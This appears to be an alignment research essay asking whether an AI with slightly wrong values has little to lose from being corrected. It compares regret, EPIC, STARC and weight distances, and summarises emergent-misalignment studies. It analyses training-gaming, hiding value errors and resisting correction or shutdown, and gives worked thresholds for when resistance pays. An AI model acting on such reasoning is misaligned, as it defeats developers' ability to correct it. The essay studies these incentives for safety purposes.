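# Measuring how far an AI's learned values are from the intended ones

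## Why the size of a value error matters for correction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. Developers of modern systems seldom write the goals down. They train a system on examples and feedback, and it can learn values that differ from the intended ones. Correction is a change, typically further training, that makes the AI act on the intended values instead of the learned ones.

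An AI that can plan might foresee its correction and interfere, for instance by hiding the error. Whether it has reason to interfere may depend on the size of the error. An AI whose values are almost right seems to have almost nothing to lose from being corrected. If so, a small value error, or near miss, is relatively easy to correct, and developers have a fairly wide margin for error.

However, "almost right" needs a measure, and there are several candidates: the distance between two systems' parameters, disagreement in their behaviour, regret, and EPIC and STARC, two distances designed for comparing reward functions. These measures can produce very different scores for the same pair of systems. Each should be judged by whether a low score guarantees that the AI would lose little, by its own values, from being corrected.

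### The near-miss argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The AI's learned values differ only slightly from the intended ones.
2. So a corrected future is almost as good, by the AI's own values, as an uncorrected one.
3. So the AI gains little by resisting correction.
4. So it does not resist, and the developers correct the error.

This is a reconstruction. The best-known earlier version is a claim by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about corrigible AI, meaning AI that cooperates with its developers' attempts to fix it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the central passage. Christiano says that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences will tend to persist or drift further. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences.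 It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the rough version improved. A range of nearby imperfect starting points therefore leads to the same place, as a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. Max Harms, who proposes corrigibility as an AI's sole goal, similarly claims that almost-corrigible systems should help their developers make them more corrigible, in a passage that Jeremy Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*.

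Christiano and Harms reach the same conclusion as the near-miss argument, but for a different reason. Their agent accepts correction because of what it wants, and how much it would lose by being corrected matters little. This reasoning doesn't extend to an AI with a fixed goal of its own that merely happens to be close to the intended one, since by Christiano's own account its distortion would tend to persist. The claim that an AI with a small value error loses little by being corrected therefore needs separate support.

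*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the basin to any sufficiently capable AI whose goals start close enough to full alignment. Such an AI could work out, or be persuaded, that it should keep learning human values. The essay sets three conditions: the AI is willing to change how it ranks its options, the process of change aims at human values, and repeated changes make net progress without leaving the basin. On the first condition, the essay concedes that an AI cannot use its present utility function (the ranking it now acts on) to decide whether to replace that function, because the answer will always be "No". Strictly, the answer could also be indifference, if the replacement led to equally good results. The near-miss argument is compatible with all this as long as the "No" expresses only a weak preference.

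Whether an error can be corrected may depend on its direction as well as its size. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the possibility that the overseers' own values are distorted, in which case a basin around corrigibility is not enough and human values need one too. One respondent guesses that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If so, one error could be corrected while another of the same size is not, and a distance measure that treats all directions alike would not distinguish them.

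Gillen's own objection is to the last step. Even if an AI does not resist correction, its developers still have to find the error. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, while the customer needs a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can fix the leaks and drag they find on the lake, but a storm loads the hull in ways that lake tests do not. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its reasons for acting. Training against each visible fault may only teach the system to pass the tests. Gillen accepts that catching each problem slightly improves the odds, but he thinks this approach will almost certainly fail. He bases that estimate on imagining flaws that tests would miss, and he admits this method could overcount. His objection is about detecting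 errors, so it would apply equally to an AI that had nothing to lose from correction.

### The goal-guarding reply

The reply that bears directly on motive is that almost any goal is better served if the agents holding it keep it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reconstructs what he calls the classic goal-guarding story. It concerns a model whose goals reach beyond the episode, the stretch of activity over which training hands out reward. The story has three parts:

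- the model's goal does better if agents with that goal survive and gain power;
- if the model does whatever earns reward during training, the goals that come out the other end will be ones it wants promoted, and otherwise less so;
- those surviving goals will later have enough power behind them to repay the effort.

An AI for which all three hold has reason to hide its error and play along, a strategy Carlsmith calls training-gaming. The first part does not depend on the error's size, because even a goal that is one per cent off target is more likely to be achieved if it survives.

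Carlsmith finds that first part plausible but has more doubts about the second. The second part's extreme form, the crystallization hypothesis, is that a model's goals stop changing once it starts to game its training. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who accepts billions from an eccentric trillionaire to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his neurons to reinforce good stacking. Crystallization implies that the altruist can keep his altruism by stacking well. Carlsmith thinks he would more likely come to love good brickwork. Katja Grace also pointed out to Carlsmith that if many different goals would all motivate the same good conduct in training, nothing in training stops a model from switching between them. A model that wants paperclips could come to want staples, and a model that foresaw this would have little reason to game its training.

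So the story needs a looser form, in which the AI's goals change a little and the AI tolerates the change. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. First, the differences may not matter to the AI, much as people are fairly relaxed about how new books and friendships shift their values. He adds that he has not said what makes people indifferent in this way, so it is unclear whether the comparison applies to an AI. Second, the differences may matter, but only enough that the AI values its successor's results somewhat less. For example, if training turns a paperclip maximizer into a blue-paperclip maximizer, the successor must use some resources on paint, but it still makes paperclips.

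If, for illustration, paint takes 2 per cent of the budget, the change leaves the original maximizer with about 2 per cent fewer paperclips. A change from paperclips to staples leaves it with almost none, although the two edits are about equally small when described in words. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with an animal-rights activist who takes a factory-farm job to earn money for donations. Her plan can still work if the job hardens her somewhat, but it fails if she stops caring about animals. He concludes that one has to consider how large the changes are, and says he is unsure how large training would make them.

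He also notes a tension with the idea that value is fragile. Under extreme optimisation, small differences between two agents' utility functions may matter so much that each agent's ideal future is nearly worthless to the other. The 2 per cent discount assumes instead that the successor, even when optimising as hard as it can, still produces roughly what the original wanted.

An AI's tolerance for small changes to its values can favor either deception or honesty. In Carlsmith's story it favors deception, because an AI that can tolerate the drift caused by training has more to gain from playing along until training ends. The near-miss argument concerns tolerance of the correction itself, which favors honesty because it leaves the AI with little to protect. The same AI may face both changes, and one may be larger than the other. It might then accept a drift it hardly minds to avoid a correction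 it minds a great deal.

An AI can have some reason to resist correction without resisting. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith breaks the incentive to seize power into five factors, which he also means to cover interference with goal modification. Applied to correction, they are how good the AI finds the future in which it cooperates, how good it finds the future in which it resists successfully, how much it dislikes the means, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be. A small value error, on the right measure, shrinks the gap between the two futures but doesn't change the other three factors. Carlsmith makes the same point in a later essay, where he argues that we can conclude little from an incentive that comes from one part of an AI's motives until we weigh all its motives and options together.

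This limits what the near-miss argument can show, even under favourable assumptions. Carlsmith discusses Nick Bostrom's example of an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. The AI gains only a little extra certainty, but that is enough because Bostrom supposes that takeover has practically no downside for it. If the same AI also cared about something else, such as a week at home with its family, that small gain would no longer be enough. Having little to gain therefore keeps an AI from resisting correction only if resistance has a downside or a risk.

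### Reward, return and regret

We can make "little" precise using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For an assistant that books a commuter's trains, it might include the date, the timetable and the commuter's calendar. An *action* is an option available in that state, such as booking the early train. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. The intended reward, R_H, represents what the developers want, and the learned reward, R_A, represents what the AI has come to pursue.

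The *return* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. J_H is the return measured with the intended reward, and J_A is the return measured with the learned one.

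*Regret* is the return lost, under a given reward, by following one policy instead of a better one. The human loss is the regret, under the intended reward, from leaving the AI uncorrected. The stake is the regret, under the AI's learned reward, from replacing its policy with the corrected one.

Rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each step in a task of fixed length, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Decision theorists say that utility is fixed only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A stake of 5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another quantity. It can be compared with the *range*, which is the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can reach under the same reward. It can also be compared with what the AI would lose by resisting, which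 the AI would count in the same units, so the scale cancels.

A *metric* is a distance with four properties: it is never negative, it is zero only between identical things, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A *pseudometric* also allows a distance of zero between different things. This suits reward functions because two that differ only in scale imply the same behavior and should be treated as the same.

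All of this assumes that the AI can be modelled as having a reward function. A neural network is a large array of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and none of those numbers is labelled "punctuality". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments about AI risk assume agents are well described as having and optimising goals, and that this assumption may not be obvious. He also stresses that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own aims, for example, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. A learned reward that left out such competing concerns would misstate how much the AI has at stake. Whether researchers can recover any such function from a language model is a separate question.

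### Four readings of "slightly"

Thorstad observes that, under common definitions, a system is misaligned even if it only slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He says arguments for catastrophe need far more severe misalignment, such as an AI that gives human disempowerment much less negative weight than it should. An assistant that slightly overvalues punctuality is a similarly everyday case, and is simple enough to work through in numbers.

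Suppose the assistant books trains for 250 working days a year, and rewards are not discounted over time. The late train arrives on time nine days in ten. The early train is always on time, but taking it means half an hour less sleep. The intended reward gives 1 for arriving on time and subtracts 0.105 for the lost sleep, so the late train scores 0.9 on average, the early train scores 0.895, and booking no train scores 0. The developers therefore slightly prefer the late train. Now suppose there are three assistants, each of which overvalues punctuality in a different way.

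Assistant A gives punctual arrival a reward of 1.1 instead of 1. It therefore scores the early train at 0.995 and the late one at 0.99, so it books the early train every day. Assistant B gives punctual arrival a reward of 10 and also books the early train every day. Assistant C has the correct rewards for ordinary days but is missing an exception. On one day in the year, the commuter's child is ill, and the intended reward for making no booking is 50. C's learned reward for making no booking is 0, so it books the late train as usual.

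| Assistant | Error in the reward's numbers | Days it acts differently | Human loss (share of range) | Stake (share of range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one weight 10% too high | 250 of 250 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| B | one weight ten times too high | 250 of 250 | 0.6% | 9% |
| C | one exception missing | 1 of 250 | 18% | 0.4% |

"Slightly" can refer to any of the four numerical columns. The error in the reward's numbers is a proxy for a difference in parameters, and by that measure A is slightly off and B is not. If we instead count the days on which behavior differs, C is the one that is slightly off, and A is as wrong as it could be.

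Ranking the errors by human loss gives yet another order. The website Reducing Suffering uses "near miss" for alignment that is mostly correct but slightly wrong, which could have disastrous results, including astronomical suffering. C is a small-scale example, in which a tiny fault in the specification badly harms the person on the one day it matters. Yet by its own reckoning, C would lose only the equivalent of a single average commute by being corrected. The near-miss argument is most attractive here because the error that hurts the commuter most is also the one the assistant has least reason to defend. The gap between 18 per cent and 0.4 per cent also shows why regret is not a metric, since the loss in one direction need not equal the loss in the other.

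A and B make the same booking every day, so no one could distinguish them using a record of these bookings. The human loss is also identical, because it depends only on what they do. Yet B would lose about eighteen times as large a share of its range from correction as A would. Developers would be wrong to conclude from the commuter's mild annoyance that B has little to lose.

The near-miss argument infers that if an AI's values are only slightly wrong, a corrected future is almost as good for the AI. This follows immediately only if "slightly" refers to the AI's stake, meaning how much worse the corrected future is by its own values, which developers cannot observe directly. They can inspect parameters, watch behaviour and count the harm to people, and may have good evidence that the error is slight on those measures. But anyone who starts from one of those measures needs a theorem, or at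 least some evidence, that a small error on it implies a small stake.

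## What an AI would lose by being corrected

Write π_A for the policy the AI follows now and π_H for the policy it would follow after correction. The stake and the human loss are then:

stake = J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H)

human loss = J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A)

Both formulas compare the same two policies, the first by the AI's values and the second by the intended ones. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced EPIC, considers the same pair of regrets. Under certain conditions, a small EPIC distance limits both.

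Neither quantity can be negative if each policy is the best available under its own reward. But if an incompetent AI's present policy serves R_A poorly, the corrected policy might happen to serve R_A better, and the AI would gain from correction. The rest of this discussion assumes competent policies, since an incompetent AI is less likely to resist successfully.

### Neither loss limits the other

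Suppose an AI can choose among three outcomes, X, Y and Z, which the two rewards value as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned value | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The AI chooses Z, and a corrected AI would choose X. The stake is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the human loss is 1 − 0 = 1. For example, X might be the approval of a drug that works, Z the slightly quicker approval of a drug that doesn't, and Y no approval. The developers wanted a working drug, but the AI learned to value approval, with a mild preference for speed. The AI would lose little by its own values if it switched from Z to X, but patients would lose the benefit of a working drug if it didn't.

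Other values reverse the result.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Learned value | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AI again chooses Z and a corrected AI would again choose X, but now the stake is 1 and the human loss is 0.01. For example, X could be a working drug as a tablet, and Z the same drug as a syrup. People slightly prefer tablets, while the AI wants syrup and cares about nothing else.

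We can make the ratio between the two losses as large as we like by moving 0.99 closer to 1 in either table. So neither the stake nor the human loss is always within a fixed multiple of the other, whether that multiple is ten or a thousand.

In the syrup case, developers could let the AI have its way and lose almost nothing, but only while what is good for syrup production is also nearly best for human welfare. An AI that wants nothing but syrup would sacrifice anything else for it, so if the two conflicted, both the AI's loss from being corrected and the developers' loss from leaving it alone could be large.

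Y affects how small the first stake looks, even though nobody ever picks it. Without Y, the AI's values in the first table run only from 0.99 to 1, so the stake of 0.01 becomes the AI's entire range, but its preference between the two drugs hasn't changed. Adding a terrible outcome that the AI would never choose makes any stake a smaller share of its range. The range is useful for comparing rewards, but we can't tell from it alone whether an AI would resist.

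Both losses also depend on which outcomes the AI can reach. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states and an agent that has learned the user's favourite correctly but swapped the other two. While the agent can reach the favourite, it goes there and both losses are zero. If it can no longer reach the favourite, it goes to the user's least favourite state instead. An agent that foresaw this could therefore have something to lose from correction while its behaviour was still faultless.

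### The best-response distance

The same kind of regret turns up in work on inferring preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a predictor that watches someone act and tries to infer the reward behind the actions. The person watched is still learning, like a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. To score the predictor's guesses, the paper defines a *best-response distance*. For a single choice it is

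D_BR(R*, R) = max R*(a) − R*(a_R)

Here R* is the true reward, R is the estimate, the maximum runs over all actions a, and a_R is the best action according to R. The distance is how much true reward someone would give up by acting on the estimate. The version for longer tasks compares whole policies in the same way.

The best-response distance equals the human loss when R* is the intended reward and R is the learned one, and it equals the stake when the roles are swapped. Although it is called a distance, it is not symmetric. In the first drug example, it is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other.

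Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this measure is comparatively easy to keep low for a learner whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, with no changing state, the predictor can assume that the learner's latest action has the highest reward. Its total best-response distance then exceeds the learner's total regret by at most 1. No predictor is guaranteed to recover the reward's numbers from such a learner. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This behaviour fits a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other, but it fits equally well a reward that is the same for every action.

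If the learner is an AI and developers want to move it to a different action, the stake is 1 under one of those two rewards and 0 under the other, and nothing the AI has done distinguishes them. Developers who know what they want can calculate the human loss from the AI's choices, but to calculate the stake they need to know how much the AI values an option it never takes.

An AI's choices reveal more about its values if it sometimes takes inferior options. A *Boltzmann policy* chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If one action is twice as likely as another, its reward is (log 2)/β higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the Boltzmann policies for two rewards are close enough, the best-response distance between the rewards is small too. This would give a guarantee about how much the AI would lose by being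 corrected, but only if the AI makes mistakes less often when they lose it more reward. A capable AI that almost never makes mistakes would provide few to measure.

### Chains of small corrections

Developers rarely correct a system only once. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons for changing an AI's goal: the developers specified it wrongly, the AI learned it wrongly, or the developers now want something else. The third can recur indefinitely. We might hope that if the AI loses little from each change, it also loses little from the whole series.

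That hope depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct journey is never longer than one through a third point. Gleave and colleagues want their distance to obey this rule so that researchers can use an easily evaluated stand-in for a true reward that is hard to evaluate. If the two are close, another reward's distance from the true one is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the small gap between the stand-in and the true reward. The stake doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as an example with three successive versions of an AI choosing among outcomes a, b and c shows.

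| | a | b | c | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | a |
| Version 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | b |
| Version 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | c |

Replacing version 1 with version 2 changes the result from a to b, a loss of only 0.01 by version 1's values. Replacing version 2 with version 3 changes it from b to c, a loss of only 0.01 by version 2's values. But replacing version 1 with version 3 changes it from a to c, a loss of 1 by version 1's values. If the triangle inequality held, that loss would be at most 0.02.

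The two small losses don't add up to the total because a different agent judges each one. Outcome c is nearly perfect by version 2's goal but worthless by version 1's. In Hudson's model, an agent judges a future with a changed goal by its current goal, and it takes into account that its successor will act on the new one. A version 1 that reasoned this way and expected both corrections would treat the first as the loss of everything it values, so it may resist that correction even though it would lose almost nothing if no second one followed.

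A series of corrections is harmless if each one undoes part of a single original error and the intended reward doesn't change. The AI can then foresee where the series ends, and in total, it stands to lose only the difference between acting on its current values and acting on the values at that endpoint. The series becomes dangerous when the AI can't predict the endpoint or the endpoint keeps moving. Developers could then keep every change small and still give the AI a strong reason to stop the first one.

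### When resisting pays

Whether a given stake is enough to motivate resistance depends on what else the AI could lose. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the general point that disempowering humanity has expected losses as well as benefits for an AI, so we should not expect an AI to try it if the expected losses are greater. For an AI that maximises expected utility, we can calculate the balance exactly.

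Set the value of getting its own way at 1. Accepting correction is worth 1 − d, where d is the stake on this scale. A failed attempt to resist is worth f, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Resisting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × f on average, so it beats accepting when

p + (1 − p)f > 1 − d

If failure is worse than success, so that f is below 1, this rearranges to

p > 1 − d/(1 − f)

With d = 0.01 and f = 0, the AI needs a better than 99 per cent chance of success for resisting correction to be worthwhile, but with the same d and f = 0.98, it needs only a better than 50 per cent chance. In the second case, the AI loses 0.02 if it resists and fails, twice what it loses by accepting correction, so at a 50 per cent chance of success the expected loss is the same either way.

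An AI with d = 0.5 and f = 0 has the same 50 per cent threshold, although its stake is fifty times as large. Both AIs lose half as much by accepting correction as they would by failing to prevent it. An AI resists when its chance of failing is below d/(1 − f), the ratio of the loss from correction to the loss from failed resistance. Both losses are in the AI's own units, so the ratio can be calculated without deciding how many units of AI satisfaction equal one unit of human welfare.

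A small stake therefore protects developers only if the AI would lose much more by resisting and failing. Suppose an AI tries to hide its error, but the developers notice and carry out the correction they had already planned. Then f = 1 − d and the threshold is zero, so the AI has nothing to lose by trying, however small its stake. The calculation also uses the AI's own estimates, so an overconfident AI might resist when its real chances are poor, and an AI that wrongly fears a severe penalty might accept correction when resisting would have been better for it.

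The threshold covers four of the five factors in Carlsmith's framework, leaving out the AI's dislike of the means, which he calls "inhibition". Suppose this dislike lowers the value of successful resistance from 1 to 1 − k. If k is at least as large as d, and failure is no better than correction, the AI has no reason to resist, even if it is certain to win. A mild distaste for deception is therefore enough to cancel a stake of 0.01.

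An AI whose values are mostly right may well have that distaste, since developers presumably intended it. But the error could be in that part of its values, and then an AI with little to lose from correction would also have little distaste for deception. The distaste can also be too weak when the stakes are large. Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for misalignment in which an AI could value feasible progress on some goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose an AI counts deceiving its developers as a fixed loss of 5 units. If getting its own way is worth 100 units and it would lose 1 per cent of that by being corrected, deception would gain it only 1 unit, so it has no reason to deceive them. If getting its own way is worth 10,000 units, the same 1 per cent is 100 units, and the distaste for deception no longer deters it.

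Very capable AIs are difficult for the same reason. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI risk imagines a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system is unlikely to fail, and it can probably find a route it doesn't object to. With p = 0.999 and f = 0, a stake just over 0.001 is enough.

When corrections come in a series, the chance of success an AI needs before it resists one depends on what its successors would do. Suppose that an AI acts only after the developers have finished correcting it, that any version that tries to stop the corrections has a 95 per cent chance of success, and that failure is worth 0. Version 2 in the table above would need a 99 per cent chance to resist, so it accepts the change to version 3. Version 1 can foresee that accepting the first correction will therefore lead to c, which it values at 0, while resisting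 is worth 0.95. It resists because version 2 would accept the next correction.

A designer could also try to remove what the AI would lose by being corrected, rather than rely on the loss being small. Under Hudson's proposal, the AI's reward for each action is the value that action would have under the original goal if the AI refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The AI cares only about this immediate reward, so accepting always scores higher, whether the update is a minor repair or a completely different goal. Hudson notes that this does not strictly discourage an action that happens to block updates without lowering the reward, so interfering with the update system must lower it at least a little.

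### Resources and risk

The letters in the threshold stand for utility, which may not rise in proportion to money, computing power or anything else developers can count. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it were misaligned, it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poor chance of a successful rebellion.

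*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the utility function u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. An AI with this utility function would value a 50% chance of $100 as much as a certain $38 or so, whereas a risk-neutral AI would value it at $50.

The effect is much larger at higher stakes. Suppose an AI would end up with $1,000 if it got its own way, $400 if it accepted correction and nothing if it resisted and failed. A risk-neutral AI should resist if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. An AI with the curved utility would need a chance of about 98 per cent, because losing 60 per cent of the $1,000 would reduce its utility by only about 2 per cent. But if correction left it only $5, its threshold would be about 5 per cent. Risk aversion therefore helps developers only if the AI would still get a reasonable amount of what it wants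 after correction.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to train this disposition into four language models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as a copy of itself would when shown the description. In the test questions, a moderate and fairly reliable payoff represented cooperation, and a small chance of a large payoff represented rebellion. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models picked the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average. Versions trained directly on the original question format did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on questions near the point of indifference. The questions offered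 only hypothetical money, and an AI that answers them cautiously might still behave differently if it had a real chance to evade retraining.

### Shutdown and botched repairs

The discussion so far assumes that the corrected AI pursues the intended reward competently. If something else happens after the intervention, the stake is J_A(π_A) minus the value the AI assigns to that outcome. Hudson points out that shutdown can be seen as a change of goal, and a change of goal as shutdown followed by replacement with a different agent. The stake therefore depends on what, if anything, replaces the AI.

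In the first drug example, a corrected AI makes the working drug and loses 0.01. If developers switch it off and nobody continues the project, the result is Y, no approved drug, and the AI's stake is 1. An AI whose values are almost right may therefore lose little from correction but much from shutdown. If the developers switch it off and build a successor that makes the working drug, its stake is only 0.01 plus whatever it loses from the delay. All this assumes that the AI cares about its goal only as a way of producing results. Hudson calls such goals "basic". An AI that also valued having its present goal for its own sake would lose something even if its replacement produced the same drug.

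Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works through a case in which shutdown has zero value for the AI. The AI earns a reward of r at every step, with a fixed chance each time that humans switch it off for good. If it confronts them instead, it forgoes that step's reward and incurs a one-off penalty C, but they can no longer shut it down. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the expected value of cooperating is about 50.25r and that of confronting is 99r − C, so confronting is better unless C is more than about 48.75r. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown and C were zero, confronting would be better only if its chance of success were above about 51 per cent.

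The same model can cover an AI whose values narrowly miss the intended ones. Suppose the humans correct the AI instead of switching it off, and the corrected system earns 0.99r per step by the AI's original values. Cooperating is now worth about 99.5r, with 50.25r earned before the correction and 49.25r after it. Confronting is worth at most 99r because it uses up a step. The AI therefore does better to cooperate, even though it is certain to win a confrontation. But if the corrected system were just over 2 per cent worse by the AI's values, rather than 1 per cent, the AI would do better to confront, provided that confronting lost it nothing beyond that step.

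Repairs can also go wrong. In the first drug example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that retraining damages the AI so badly that it gets no drug approved, the stake is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, about eleven times the stake in a reliable repair. If failed resistance is worth 0, the AI's threshold for resisting drops from 99 to about 89 per cent. If failed resistance is worth 0.98, the AI should resist at any chance of success, since even failure is better than submitting to the repair.

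Most of what this AI stands to lose comes from the developers' unreliability, and only a small part from its disagreement with them. Botched retraining is bad for patients too, so both sides would benefit from a better method, and the AI has some reason to help develop one. But it also has a reason to hide its error until the method is ready, and patients would go without the drug that works until then.

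## Distance between weights, parameters or descriptions

The most literal measure of a value error is the distance between the intended and learned values themselves. Developers could compare the two reward functions, the weights of two neural networks, or descriptions of the values in words.

### Subtracting one reward function from another

The *L2 distance* treats a reward function as a long list of numbers, one for each possible step, and takes the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists:

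‖R_H − R_A‖ = √( Σ [R_H(s, a, s′) − R_A(s, a, s′)]² )

The sum runs over every combination of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the Euclidean distance between two reward functions can be large when they rank all policies in the same order and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that only two steps are possible, and that a reward function R gives 3 for one and 4 for the other. Multiplying R by 100 gives 300 and 400. This new function is 495 away from R, although both rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying R by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives (0.03, 0.04) and (−0.03, −0.04), which are only 0.1 apart, although they rank policies in opposite orders. A smaller multiplier would bring them closer still.

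Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make the same objection to earlier research on inferring preferences from behaviour, which measured its errors by L2 distance. They want a distance that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimise the learned reward in place of the true one. "Safe" here refers to the human loss, which can be small even when the stake is large, as the drug examples showed. A distance could therefore meet this requirement and still be a poor guide to the stake.

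One fix is to scale both reward functions to the same length before subtracting. R and 100R then have zero distance between them, while R and −R are as far apart as possible. EPIC and STARC both do this, and their distances are also unaffected by certain other changes that preserve the ranking of policies.

### Comparing networks weight by weight

Two language models can be compared by the L2 distance between their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, although neither model contains a list of rewards to subtract. This distance is easy to compute, but it can be large even when the models behave identically.

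Networks that compute the same function can have weights that are far apart. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two results. If the first unit's weights are 4 and 1 and the second's are −3 and 2, swapping the units changes the list of weights from (4, 1, −3, 2) to (−3, 2, 4, 1). The output stays the same, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists is 10. The original list is only about 5.5 from a list of zeros, so by this measure the network is closer to one whose weights are all zero than to an exact equivalent of itself. A layer with n units has n! such orderings, all of which compute the same function.

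A modest change to a model's weights could alter its behaviour widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset). The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and that advocated eradicating humanity.

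*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 others. The team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance, so the lower figure is probably fairer. Models trained on secure code, as a control, did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes another control, in which the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course and the misalignment largely disappeared.

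Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice in the same fields did not. They asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

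### How small the change can be

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is the length of their shorter dimension. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, which contains about 26 million numbers, a rank-32 correction has about 330,000 adjustable numbers and a rank-1 correction has 10,240.

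Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 correction is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. A low-rank change can still move the weights a long distance, because rank counts only the independent directions in which a matrix changes. Rao and colleagues used a large scaling factor for their rank-1 correction, so it was not necessarily small in L2 distance.

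A fairer test compares changes of similar length. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports that, for three Qwen models on a maths task, changes to randomly selected weights barely altered the models' predictions, while changes of similar length to weights chosen for their influence altered them far more.

The order of events within one training run supports the same conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models while training them to write insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, had learned at least 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Most of the misalignment appeared later, while the model was learning almost nothing new about the task. Nobody could have identified the dangerous part of training from the distance the weights had moved alone.

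### How reliable the effect is

The share of misaligned answers varies widely between models and datasets. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised that share from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Even data with no malicious content can have some effect. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, and about 5 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned.

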